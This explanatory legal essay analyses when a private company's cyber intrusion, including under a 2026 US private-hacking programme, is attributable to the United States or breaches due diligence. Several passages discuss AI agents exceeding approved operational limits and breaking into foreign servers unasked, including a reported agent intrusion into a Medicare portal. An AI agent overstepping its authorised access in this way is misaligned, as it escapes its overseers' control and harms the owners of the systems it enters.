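- Operations are "exclusively conducted on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government".
- Each company signs a contract with one of the two departments, which may require a bond of at least $1 million that the company loses if it breaks the contract.
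- A company that discovers an operation has gone beyond its approved limits must stop and immediately notify the federal centre that runs the programme.
- The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

The drafters probably insisted on so much government control because of American hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised activity "of a law enforcement agency". Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, explain that the programme appears to rely on this exemption, and that no court has squarely decided whether it protects private companies. The companies' best defence against prosecution at home is therefore that the operation is the government's.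 Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said at a panel summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) that companies have protection only if they follow the government's directions and use no discretion of their own.

The same facts make an approved operation an act of the United States. The directors are officials of two government departments, so they can give instructions on the state's behalf. They receive a proposal that identifies a target, approve it in writing and direct the company to carry it out. That is an instruction for a particular operation, which is all Article 8 requires. The operation may have been the company's idea, but the company can't start until the officials tell it to. If the officials keep operational control, as the memorandum requires,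 they probably have effective control as well.

The victim state could also rely on Article 5. American law reserves this kind of hacking for the government, and a presidential memorandum and a federal contract give the company the power to do it. The company then uses that power against a target officials have approved. *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a White House fact sheet from the day of the signing, says the companies work under the government's "direction, control, and authority".

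Loose supervision wouldn't undo the written instruction to hit the target, even if the United States argued that its control existed only on paper. Under Article 5, a company's discretion makes no difference. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy organisation, asks how much discretion companies will have once an operation is under way, which the memorandum leaves to the operating procedures.

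A second possible defence is that the programme is unlawful under American law. Bailey stressed that a memorandum can't override statutes. If a court held that the hacking law's exemption does not cover companies, the victim state might have trouble showing that American law had empowered them. That would weaken the Article 5 argument but not the Article 8 one, because an instruction need not be lawful under domestic law. A clause stating that the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the United States wouldn't help the United States either, since it can't use its own law to excuse an international wrong.

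None of this makes an approved operation illegal. The victim state must still name an obligation the United States has broken. The ceiling on harm is meant to keep operations from breaching the ban on force, but it depends on a forecast, so an operation that did more harm than expected could still breach the ban. Cooper and Chertoff also note that the memorandum does not state whether anyone more senior may approve operations above the ceiling.

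The other state is more likely to complain that its sovereignty was violated. The memorandum requires the programme to respect US international obligations, but its public text does not require consent from the country where the server is. France could make that complaint about destroyed data more easily than Britain could, given the two countries' views on sovereignty. Whether surveillance violates sovereignty is less clear. Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel of Cyber Command, told Breaking Defense that secretly gaining access to a foreign network could count as a minor trespass rather than a burglary. He was discussing the Senate bill, but the comparison also fits surveillance under the president's programme.

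### Who counts as a private hacker?

The companies may target only groups that are neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. The White House memorandum adds a presumption that a group has no such connection "unless clear intelligence exists" to show one.

This rule for choosing targets is much narrower than the legal tests for attribution. Suppose a gang that usually steals for its own profit breaks into a ministry once because an intelligence service told it to. That break-in is an act of the foreign state under Article 8, but the gang is still not "wholly operated" by the state, so an American company could get approval to attack it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also thinks the definition can include criminal groups with state support. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington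 research institute CSIS, treats all state-associated groups as off limits, but the memo's text doesn't go that far. CSIS is more convincing when it says that sorting out who is working for whom could take months of intelligence work, because Russian criminals often overlap with state-sponsored hackers and some Chinese hackers commit crimes on the side.

Suppose the victim state in the base case issued an identical memorandum. The lab has broken into a server there, it has its own investors and managers, and nobody has clear intelligence tying it to Washington. The victim state would presume that the lab was private and would not blame the United States. But if a company counts as a "group", the lab would become a legitimate target, and the victim state could approve an operation by a local security firm to disable the lab's computers in California. Washington would probably call this an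 attack by a foreign government. The argument above supports that view, because the government's officials had approved the operation in writing.

The presumption would also misclassify companies in the American programme. A company that hacks for the Justice Department one day a month isn't "wholly operated" by the US government, and foreign investigators are unlikely to have clear intelligence about a secret approval. They would presume the company was a private criminal even when it was carrying out an American operation.

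Another government might presume the opposite and treat any American company in its systems as an agent of Washington until Washington showed otherwise. The programme makes that suspicion more reasonable, because some of its rules are in a classified annex and participating companies may still carry out other lawful defensive operations of their own. An investigator who finds one of these companies inside a server may not be able to tell whether it is acting under the programme or for itself. But suspicion is not enough for legal attribution, and any countermeasures against the United States would be unlawful if the suspicion were wrong.

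This presumption could hurt American companies outside the programme most, because they would have to prove that they had no government approval. Companies inside it could face military attack. Gary Brown, Cyber Command's first senior legal counsel, told Breaking Defense that contractors who run cyber operations from their own infrastructure could become legitimate military targets.

### What has happened since August

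The operating procedures were due on 11 October 2026. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still working to fill the programme's leadership posts and had not decided how to pay or protect companies. There appears to be no public report that the two departments have issued the procedures.

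It is also unclear whether any company or AI lab has joined or any foreign government has commented. The legal and policy analyses from August and early September mention neither, but they came out before companies had a procedure for joining.

Cooper and Chertoff expect most participants to be defence and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialise in offensive hacking. Jen Ellis, a cybersecurity specialist on the Institute for Security and Technology panel, thought large companies might prefer to subcontract the work to firms without business abroad, if the rules let them. An AI lab could also stay out of the operations and sell its model to a company that takes part. Maddocks treats the sale of software to a government as ordinary commerce, and the same should be true of a sale to the government's contractor. The lab's sale would then not be an act of the United States, even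 though the hacking would be.

### A strike outside the approval

In the next variant of the base case, the lab has joined the programme. The directors approve an operation against a ransomware gang's server, and the lab damages a server that the approval doesn't cover.

Suppose first that the engineers got the address wrong, or followed the gang's files to a second machine and wiped that too. They were doing the job the government gave them, but carelessly or overzealously. If Article 5 covers the lab, Article 7 makes the damage an act of the United States, even though the contract forbade the strike and the lab forfeits its bond, because Article 7 covers acts that break the rules. The duty to stop may limit the damage, and with it the compensation the United States owes, but it doesn't change whose act it was. The public text requires the lab to notify American officials of the overrun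 but requires nobody to notify the victim state.

Suppose instead that during the approved operation the engineers notice a copy of the lab's own stolen model on an unrelated server, and go back that night to delete it. This looks like private business, and Maddocks would attribute only the lab's work for the government to the United States, not its work for itself. The answer is less certain if the engineers got in with a tool or password that the government had supplied for the programme. The Mexican officers also used means that their position gave them, but they showed their victim their rank as well, which a hacker trying to stay hidden would not do.

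The American government's best reply in the first case is probably that Article 5 doesn't apply, because federal officials make every decision and the lab only carries them out, so the lab has no governmental authority to exceed. Article 8 would then govern, and a strike on the wrong server would fall outside the instruction. But the more closely officials controlled the operation, the more likely they had effective control, in which case the lab's disobedience would not end American responsibility. If they left the lab to run the operation itself, the government would struggle to argue that the lab had no authority of its own. The victim state has the better case, although Maddocks found in 2019 that courts had yet to rule on how these rules apply to cybersecurity companies.

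AI agents could make such overruns more common. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the memorandum doesn't exclude them from the programme, and Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that agents make it more likely that approved limits will be exceeded. Cooper and Chertoff think that an agent which bypasses its limits would by definition be operating outside government supervision, so the company could be liable in American courts. Under American law, contractors can't claim the government's immunity for acts the government didn't order or authorise. International law may treat the same strike differently. A judge in Virginia could hold the lab liable because nobody had approved what its agent did, while the United States still owed the victim state compensation under Article 7.

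## What a state owes when a company acts on its own

If the victim state finds no evidence that the United States ordered or controlled the lab's break-in, gave the lab legal power to act, or later adopted the break-in as its own, the break-in is the lab's own act. The victim state may still complain that the United States let it happen, in breach of its duty of due diligence. That duty requires a state to take feasible steps against known harm from its own territory. A state that breaches it is responsible only for its own failure.

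The failure also has to be attributable to the state, but this is usually easy to show. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, argue that a failure to exercise due diligence is an omission by the state itself, and that attributing it is far simpler than many governments seem to realise. Police officers and ministers are state organs even when they fail to act. The victim state therefore doesn't have to prove a link between the lab and the US government, only what American officials knew and what they could have done about it. If the officials did what they reasonably could, the United States has met its duty, even if the lab got into the server.

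### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The usual wording of the duty comes from *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), an International Court of Justice decision in a dispute over sea mines.

In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers in the Corfu Channel, which runs between the Greek island of Corfu and the Albanian coast. Albania then insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to enter its waters. Britain claimed a right of passage, and on 22 October it sent two cruisers and two destroyers through the channel, partly to see whether Albania would fire again. The destroyer Saumarez hit a mine, and the Volage hit another while towing her. According to the British government, 44 officers and men died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 mines in the same place. The navy had earlier swept the area and found it clear, so somebody had laid the mines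 recently.

Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but offered almost no evidence, and Albania replied that it had no navy. Britain then argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers, which sailed a few days before the explosions. The Court held that such a serious charge needed more certainty than his testimony provided. It also held that a treaty of friendship between Albania and Yugoslavia did not show that they had committed a crime together, and nobody ever proved who laid the mines.

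Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it. The Court refused to infer this merely because the mines were in Albanian waters. Control of territory doesn't by itself show that a state knew, or ought to have known, what happened there, and it doesn't shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to give an explanation, and it can't avoid this by saying only that it doesn't know what happened. Because a foreign victim can't investigate freely inside another country, the Court let Britain rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, as long as the evidence left no reasonable doubt.

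Much indirect evidence suggested that Albania knew about the minelaying. It kept a close watch on the channel, and shortly before the explosions its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the minefield was discovered, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It also opened no inquiry, though Greece did. Naval experts appointed by the Court calculated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area and passed within about 500 metres of the shore. In a test on a moonless night, observers at one of the lookout posts could see and hear a small motor ship with all its lights out. The experts concluded that lookouts doing their job normally must have noticed the minelaying.

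The Court found that the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge. Albania therefore had to warn shipping, partly because a state must not knowingly let its territory serve "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". A general notice to all ships might have been impossible if the mines had been laid only the night before, but the lookouts reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody warned it. The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions and ordered further proceedings to decide how much it owed. The vote was eleven to five, according to *International Court of Justice* (1949), a note in the journal *International Organization*.

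Lawyers often cite the judgment to show that a state is responsible if it should have known about the harm. It is weaker authority for that than it seems, because the Court found from indirect evidence that Albania did know. That evidence depended on Albania's unusually close watch over a narrow strait. To prove in the same way that Washington knew about the lab's break-in, the victim state would need comparable evidence, such as evidence that a federal official worked alongside the lab's security team.

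### What the victim state has to prove

Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the Corfu Channel duty to cyber operations. Rule 6 sets out the duty, and Rule 7 covers the steps a state must take to meet it. *Debugging the Tallinn Manual 2.0's Application of the Due Diligence Principle* (Patrick 2019) goes through the experts' commentary on both rules. *Scenario 05*, a hypothetical case in the CCDCOE-hosted *International cyber law: interactive toolkit*, breaks the duty into elements, all of which the victim state must establish.

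The home state owes a duty only if the operation comes from or passes through its territory, or uses infrastructure under its control. In the base case the engineers are in the United States, so this condition is easily met. Other countries could also owe a duty. Norway's government said in 2021 that it doesn't matter whether the hackers are in the country or only using its machines from abroad. If the lab's engineers worked through a rented server in Oslo, Norway would have to act once it knew about the operation.

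The operation must also be contrary to the victim state's rights. This requirement is hard to apply when the hacker is a company, since Schmitt and Watts maintain that only states can violate sovereignty. The toolkit's test is whether the operation would have been unlawful if the home state had carried it out. The victim state's lawyers must therefore identify an obligation that the United States would have breached if its own officials had deleted the model. The only promising candidate is again the obligation to respect sovereignty.

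The duty applies only if the consequences are serious. The Tallinn experts borrowed this threshold from environmental law, particularly the *Trail Smelter* arbitration over smoke from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia that damaged American forests and farmland. Patrick reads the tribunal's decision against Canada as settling that the duty covers private companies. Some of the Tallinn experts would have accepted a lower threshold of "significant" or "substantial" harm. The Dutch government doesn't require physical damage, and the Czech government gives the example of an operation that seriously affects hospitals. Denmark's government excludes inconvenience and minor disruption.

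The complaint probably fails here in the base case. In *Scenario 05*, hackers delete so much data from private companies' computers that the machines stop working, and the owners restore them at considerable cost. Our lab deletes one file that somebody stole from it, and the server keeps running.

The experts also declined to add together the damage done from different countries' territory. An operation run through machines in ten countries could therefore do serious harm overall without any of the ten having a duty to stop its share. Patrick criticises this position because botnets work that way.

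The home state must have known about the operation or, on most views, should have known, which is called constructive knowledge. Norway's government explains constructive knowledge as what a state would have learned in the normal course of events, so it is easier to show if the hackers used well-known malware than if they used something new and sophisticated. New Zealand's government thinks any binding duty should require actual knowledge. In *Scenario 05*, hackers use the home state's government network, and the toolkit treats this as probably enough for constructive knowledge.

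Finally, the home state must have failed to take feasible measures, and what is feasible depends on the country. In the Tehran Hostages case, Iran had the means to protect the American embassy and didn't use them. In the Nicaragua case, the same court did not blame Nicaragua for arms smuggling into El Salvador, because smugglers could have managed it even if the government had tried to stop them. The United States has more investigators and better technology than almost any other country, so it can't easily claim that it was unable to act.

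Rule 7 gives a government some choice of method. It may shut the operation down, arrest the people behind it or simply warn the target. It may also let the operation run for a while if waiting would end it more effectively. Once a government knows an operation is under way, it must use every feasible measure to stop it. Before the operation begins, the government has to act only if it is reasonably sure that the hackers have taken material steps towards it.

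Rule 7 helps a victim state much less once the operation is over, because the experts understood "prevent" to mean "stop". If American officials learned of the break-in from the news after it ended, they would have nothing to stop. Some governments might still expect an investigation. Estonia lists investigating and prosecuting the culprits among the measures a state could take, and Costa Rica says due diligence includes redress for harm.

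### Why governments need not watch every company

The Tallinn experts found no general duty to monitor networks or to prevent every possible attack. Several governments agree, including those of Austria, the Czech Republic, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway, though they disagree about much else. One reason is that the Court held in Corfu Channel that control of territory is not enough to prove that a state should have known what happened there. A duty to know everything that happened there would contradict that. Another reason is that constant monitoring would threaten privacy. Austria's government adds that states may not use due diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights.

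However, the rule can unfortunately burden states that monitor their networks, because the experts accepted that monitoring bears on what a state knows. A government that puts inspectors in AI labs may therefore acquire duties it would have avoided by staying away. Albania's careful watch over the channel similarly became the main evidence against it. Patrick argues that the experts gave states a perverse incentive, and proposes requiring some precautions in advance.

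A few governments already expect states to do more than wait for a warning, but not to conduct constant surveillance. Costa Rica says states must exercise reasonable vigilance and take basic protective measures, such as having cybercrime laws and an incident response team. Austria says they must have a minimum of government infrastructure and capacity. The United States has all of these. Neither position clearly requires a government to license AI labs or inspect their work.

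### Is the duty binding in cyberspace?

In 2015 a group of experts from UN member governments agreed on a list of voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" that use information and communications technologies. In 2021 another group explained that under this norm a state is expected to take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end any such activity that is ongoing.

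The norm is also hard to apply to a private company, because only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act. Another paragraph of the 2015 report asks states to try to keep non-state actors from using their territory for such acts, which suggests that the experts meant to cover private hackers but worded the norm poorly. The Corfu Channel wording, which refers to acts contrary to other states' rights, avoids most of this problem.

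Many governments regard due diligence as a legal obligation in cyberspace. *Due diligence*, another page of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, lists among them Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. It also reproduces statements to the same effect from Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark, Ireland and Romania, and a 2024 common position of the African Union. Estonia's government gives the most practical argument, that without the duty, international law would leave victims defenceless whenever they couldn't prove a state was behind an attack.

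Israel's government, by contrast, said in 2020 that due diligence had not become a binding rule in cyberspace. It accepted that states cooperate voluntarily on cyber incidents, but saw no sign that they do so because they think the law requires it. The British government said in 2021 that there was not enough state practice to establish such a rule, and New Zealand's was "not yet convinced" that one existed. Canada's government describes in detail what it expects of states, but says it is still studying whether the law requires it.

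The American position matters most in the base case, but it is unclear. In 2021 the US government said it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation, but that a state which has been told of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". "Must" could mean a legal duty, in which case the United States accepts a narrow form of due diligence that begins with a notification, or only good behaviour, in which case it accepts nothing binding. A victim state should therefore notify Washington at once, because the American government would find it hardest to deny that it had to act after being told.

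Israel's government also argued that due diligence works in environmental law because the state usually controls or at least oversees the dangerous activity, as with a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This is a fair point about anonymous hackers. It seems weaker for frontier AI labs, which seem more like power plants because they are few, large and well known to their governments.

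In 2025 the UN working group left open whether states owe a general duty of care in cyberspace, but that question may be too narrow. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) describes the field as a patchwork of protective obligations. If that is right, a government that rejects a general cyber rule may still be bound by a more specific one, such as the duty to protect foreign embassies.

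### Should a failure to act make the intrusion the state's own?

Some lawyers think holding a state responsible only for an omission is not enough. Chircop (2018), in *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace* (*International and Comparative Law Quarterly*), argues that the ordinary attribution tests rarely work for cyber operations because of technical and legal difficulties. Chircop would keep the elements of due diligence as the Tallinn experts described them, but would treat the cyber operation itself as the state's act if the state failed in its duty.

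The Corfu Channel judgment gives this idea some support. The Court found that Albania had failed to give a warning, and held it responsible for the explosions and for the deaths and damage they caused, although nobody had shown that Albania laid any of the mines. But that wording came from the question Britain and Albania had put to the Court, and the Court based its answer on Albania's "grave omissions". A warning would probably have saved the ships, so Albania could owe compensation for the damage even if the minelaying was not its own act.

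A serious objection to the proposal is that it merges two wrongs, breaking into a server and failing to stop someone else from doing so. A government can commit the second without wanting the first. Schmid and Erceiş treat due diligence as part of what states must do, and attribution as part of the separate rules on whose conduct is at issue. Existing law attributes the failure to act to the state, so no new test is needed. The International Court of Justice made this distinction in the Bosnian Genocide case, when it held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the massacre.

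A defender of Chircop's proposal could reply that the line between the two sets of rules has never been clear. Schmid and Erceiş cite the legal scholar Samantha Besson's finding that attempts to place due diligence wholly on one side of it failed throughout the twentieth century. States could also adopt the proposal as a special rule for cyber operations. Finally, a government that knows about an attack and could stop it with a phone call is more than careless if it decides not to.

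That reply works best for a government that deliberately looks away. But the proposal would also cover a government that merely should have known. If an overworked official never opened the lab's email, the United States would be treated as if it had hacked the server itself, which seems wrong. States also seem unlikely to adopt the rule when several of the most powerful ones don't accept that due diligence binds them even as an ordinary duty.

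### When nobody foresaw the intrusion

AI agents create a problem that the Corfu Channel judges didn't face, because whoever laid the mines meant to lay them. One of the lab's agents, while looking for the missing model, might find the foreign server and break in without anyone at the lab having asked for or expected it.

*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law arguably requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. This duty would cover malfunctions as well as misuse, and would protect foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign states. The article acknowledges that state responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

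Whether this concession defeats the argument depends on what the state has to know. If it has to know about the particular intrusion, the United States has no duty until its government learns what the agent is doing. The lab's knowledge isn't enough, because the lab isn't part of the state. But an agent may stay inside a system for days. If the lab discovers the intrusion on Monday and tells the government, and the agent is still copying files on Wednesday, the government can no longer rely on its initial ignorance.

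The state might instead only have to know that this lab's agents had done similar things before. That is closer to Ireland's 2023 position, under which a state that is aware of an identifiable risk must take reasonable measures against it. But Ireland's example is a risk that someone "intend[s]" to conduct harmful cyber activities, and in this case no person intends to. Norway's idea of the normal course of events may fit better. A regulator that had received three reports of the same lab's agents entering other people's systems would find it hard to argue that a fourth intrusion was unexpected.

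The broadest possibility is that due diligence applies once a state knows in general that AI agents sometimes break into systems, as an OpenAI agent did with an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. Everyone now knows this, so due diligence would become a duty to regulate AI labs. Costa Rica comes close to supporting such a duty, because it recognises a separate duty to minimise the risk of significant cross-border harm, including non-physical harm, whether or not the underlying activity is lawful. Environmental law also has a precautionary principle for dangers that are uncertain but may be severe or irreversible. Patrick would extend its logic to cyber risks, but the Tallinn experts refused to do so.

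The middle view, that specific warnings about a lab are enough to trigger the duty, seems the most sensible. A government that receives such warnings can act on them, for example by asking the lab to restrict what its agents can reach. If the duty required knowledge of the exact intrusion, a government could ignore repeated warnings about a lab without breaching it. If general knowledge were enough, nearly every government with an AI industry would be under suspicion, with no clear way to meet the duty. But this is an argument about how the law should develop, and few states have said anything that would commit them to it.

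### A day's warning to the FBI

In the last variant, the lab's engineers plan the break-in themselves. The day before, the lab's lawyer tells the FBI which server the engineers will enter and what they will delete. The agent who takes the call thanks the lawyer and does nothing, and the engineers go ahead.

The break-in is still the lab's act, because the FBI's silence does not count as an instruction and the FBI did not control the operation. The victim state's complaint therefore has to be about the FBI's inaction.

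Knowledge is easy to prove here. The FBI is part of the American state, so the United States knew a day ahead, whereas Albania's coastal command had less than two hours after its lookouts reported the ships. The lab had not started the operation, but it had an address, a plan and a date, which should satisfy the Tallinn experts' requirement of material steps. Canada's government likewise expects states to stop imminent operations. Acting was also feasible, since the agent could have reminded the lawyer that American law forbids the break-in, or had someone warn the other government.

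The complaint still has the weaknesses of the base case. Deleting one file probably does not cause serious enough harm, and the United States may argue that the deletion would have been lawful even if its own officials had done it. It could add that its 2021 statement concerned activity already happening and presumably referred to notifications from other governments, not from the hackers' lawyer.

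Suppose the server also held a hospital's patient records, and the engineers' clumsy work shut the hospital down for a week. The harm is serious enough, but the victim state must show that the FBI knew or should have known about it. If the lawyer told the FBI about the hospital, the case against the United States is strong, at least among governments that accept the duty. If he said only that the engineers would delete one file, the FBI knew about the break-in but perhaps not about the danger to the hospital. The victim state would then argue that any competent investigator would have asked what else was on the server.

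The United States could face serious consequences for a breach of due diligence even though the hack was not its act. A phone call would probably have prevented the damage, so the victim state could claim compensation for all of it, as Britain did for its ships. Denmark, France and Switzerland also say that such a breach can justify countermeasures.

The victim state would have a better argument if the intrusion were still under way when the state discovered it. Its embassy could then call the State Department, name the lab and ask for help. Japan's government thinks that a state that is credibly warned of possible serious harm must at least use its influence over people it funds. A lab with large federal contracts might count as one of them. If Washington did nothing, it would be failing to take the one step that it has itself said a state must take.

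## Proxies and degrees of state involvement

A lawyer eventually has to say yes or no to whether a company's intrusion counts as an act of the United States. Ministers usually need finer distinctions, because whether Washington ordered the break-in, helped with it, knowingly allowed it or knew nothing about it matters when they are choosing between a quiet phone call, a public accusation, sanctions and a counterattack. A government that pays hackers and one that fails to catch them may both escape legal attribution, but few victims would treat them alike. Political scientists therefore tend to place state involvement on a scale.

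Diplomats often use the word "proxies" for hackers with varying degrees of state involvement, but they don't agree on its meaning. *'Proxies' and Cyberspace* (Maurer, 2016) found that two landmark documents on rules for cyberspace mention proxies without defining them, and that the term is hard to translate. *Holding cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh et al., 2026), a study of Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine, applies the term to units working for intelligence services, criminals whom the state tolerates, and commercial enterprises. A workable definition of a proxy is a non-state actor that carries out cyber operations to a state's benefit with that state's direction, support or tolerance.

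### Maurer's three relationships

Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) divides proxies by how tightly a state holds them.

**Delegation** means the state hands a task to a proxy and closely supervises the proxy's work. Maurer's example is the American contractors that work for US Cyber Command. *Projecting Power*, Mannan's review of Maurer's book, lists the controls on them. The firms must be American-owned or obtain a special exemption, and employees on the job must be US citizens with top secret clearance. They may not work remotely, and some sit in the same building as the officials they serve. A contractor that leaks secrets or sends the work abroad risks civil penalties or arrests. Maurer calls this a "tight leash" and recommends it to other governments because a closely watched contractor is less likely to act on its own.

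**Orchestration** is a looser arrangement in which the state gives money, training or encouragement to a group that already shares its aims, and leaves it a good deal of freedom. Maurer's example comes from an American indictment of hackers who worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guards and got into the systems of a small dam about 20 miles from New York City. They had been acting independently, for political reasons, before the Iranian state began to support them.

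**Sanctioning** here means tolerating, not punishing. In 2007, after Estonia's government decided to move a Soviet-era statue out of the capital's centre, hackers flooded Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites with so much traffic that people couldn't use them. Maurer attributes the attack to a pro-Russian youth movement and argues that the Russian government knew about it and chose not to stop it.

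A state can move between these relationships. *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018) describes Maurer's account of how China's government first tolerated patriotic hackers, then supported them, and under Xi Jinping has tried to bring them under control.

Maurer's definition of a proxy covers anyone who contributes directly to an offensive operation that a beneficiary knowingly enables, so it can include both an American defence contractor and an Iranian student. His account of how tightly the United States controls its contractors may be going out of date. Karpf points out in *Section 1604* that the Senate defence bill would let a company do access work with its own staff and equipment, though still under Cyber Command's authority. The founder of a cyber company, discussing the administration's new policy on private hacking with Defense One (2026), expected "a private-sector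 person" to push the button.

Weber doubts that contracts fully explain the American case. US security firms have been hesitant to publish reports on hacking groups from the United States and Europe, although one of them voluntarily exposed Chinese and Russian groups. Weber thinks this could count as orchestration, since the firms serve the government's aims without an order. That seems to stretch the category, because an orchestrating state has to provide some support, not just share the firms' outlook. The lab in the base case shares the US government's dislike of model theft but got nothing from the government. By Maurer's definition the lab isn't a proxy, because the government didn't knowingly enable the deletion, though it may have benefited from it.

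Maurer places delegation above the legal thresholds of effective and overall control, and orchestration below them. This works as a rough guide, but Maurer classifies whole relationships, and a lawyer has to attribute a particular act. Suppose a company hacks under Cyber Command's supervision on Monday and breaks into a server for its own reasons on Tuesday. It is on what Maurer calls a tight leash on both days, but under Article 8 only Monday's hacking is an act of the United States.

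### Healey's ten steps

Jason Healey's "spectrum of state responsibility" sorts governments by what they did in an attack, rather than by their relationship with the attackers. In *Beyond Attribution*, written for the Atlantic Council, Healey (2012) complained that analysts would not name a country until technical forensics had identified the attacking machines. He argued that policymakers often need to know who is to blame more than who did it, and that they should hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out. The legal results in the right-hand column are estimates based on the tests for attribution and due diligence, and are not Healey's.

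| Step | The home government's part | Probable legal result |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | None, since it has met its duty |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but can't stop the attack | Usually none, since due diligence requires only feasible steps |
| State-ignored | Knows about the attack but won't act | Possible breach of due diligence |
| State-encouraged | Encourages the attackers as a matter of policy, while they run the attack | Possible breach of due diligence |
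| State-shaped | Gives some support, while the attackers run the attack | Possible breach of due diligence, and perhaps a separate wrong for the support |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates the attackers, for instance by "suggesting" details | Borderline case for attribution |
| State-ordered | Directs the attackers to act on its behalf | Attribution |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of members of its own cyber forces, who attack | Attribution, if they act in an official capacity |
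| State-executed | Attacks with its own forces | Attribution |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private hackers together | Attribution |

Effective control would begin somewhere between "state-coordinated" and "state-ordered", and the looser overall control test might reach further down.

The base case belongs near the bottom of the scale of state involvement, because American law forbids the break-in and nobody in the government knew of it. "State-prohibited" fits if the authorities would have stopped the engineers after a warning, although a government can't help stop an intrusion it doesn't know about.

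The case moves up the scale as the government knows and does more. If the lab's lawyer tells the FBI the day before and the FBI does nothing, the break-in is state-ignored. It is state-encouraged if cabinet members have spent months urging American labs to take their models back and prosecutors have signalled that they won't bring charges. Even then it is not an act of the United States, for the same reason that Khomeini's general call to action did not make the embassy seizure an act of Iran. If an intelligence agency passes on the server's address, the break-in is state-shaped. It becomes state-coordinated if an official also proposes a time and a way in, and state-ordered if the official asks the lab to carry out the break-in. An approved operation under the August 2026 programme would be at least state-ordered. If government hackers worked on the server alongside the lab's engineers,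 the break-in would be state-integrated.

The political difference between two of these steps can be much larger or smaller than the legal difference. A victim state would probably be much angrier about months of official encouragement than about one FBI agent's inaction, but its legal complaint would be about the same. A minister who learns that an American official "suggested" the time of a break-in will be nearly as angry as one who learns that the official ordered it, though the legal result may be completely different.

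Healey's spectrum has no category for two of the legal routes to attribution, governmental powers under Article 5 and later adoption under Article 11. Applying the spectrum also requires facts that a victim state often can't get. Investigators who trace the intrusion to the lab's network still can't see whether anyone phoned the FBI.

Healey would deal with that gap by starting from national responsibility. This makes sense for a government that harbours hackers year after year, but in the base case it would blame Washington simply because the company is American, which the International Law Commission's default rule avoids. His idea could be used more modestly, to judge Washington by its response once the victim state has notified it. If it helps, it shows that the attack was prohibited, and if it refuses, it moves up to "state-ignored" on his scale.

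### Privateers and trading companies

Florian Egloff thinks the trouble starts with dividing the world into states and everyone else. His doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors* (Egloff, 2018), compares cyberspace with the sea between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, when navies shared the water with several kinds of armed private ship. Pirates robbed for themselves. Privateers were private ships that held a state license, called a letter of marque, to attack foreign vessels. Mercantile companies such as the East India Company traded overseas, sometimes cooperating with states and sometimes fighting them. Egloff examines three periods of British naval history and finds that cyberspace today most resembles the sea before the eighteenth century, when states governed it only loosely.

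He finds something close to privateering in a 2017 American criminal case, in which prosecutors accused two Russian intelligence officers of using criminal hackers to break into Yahoo. One of the hackers allegedly used the same access to make money for himself, much as a privateer kept a share of the prize. The American programme of August 2026 is even closer to a privateer's licence, because it involves written approvals and may require bonds, as governments once did of privateers.

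Egloff calls privateers and trading companies semi-state actors. In *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity*, the book that followed the thesis, he defines them as actors in a close relationship with one state that sometimes advance its interests but are not part of its organisation. Because they advance those interests only sometimes, they differ from a proxy, which acts for somebody at least in the operation that makes it a proxy. A large technology company has customers, rivals and plans of its own, so its interests may match its government's wishes at some times and conflict with them at others.

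Egloff treats large technology companies as modern mercantile companies, and Google illustrates why. In 2009 hackers broke into its systems in an attack known as Operation Aurora. Google publicly traced the attack to China in January 2010 and announced that it would stop censoring its search results there. The *New York Times* reported that Google's engineers had also gained access to a computer in Taiwan while tracing the hackers, which makes this one of the closest real precedents for the base case. The US government then had to take a position on a dispute it had not started. Google was also one of the companies whose users' data the National Security Agency collected under its PRISM programme, which Egloff discusses as an example of cooperation between technology firms and intelligence agencies. "Proxy" fits neither episode well, because Google was protecting its own systems in the first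 and supplying data under American law in the second.

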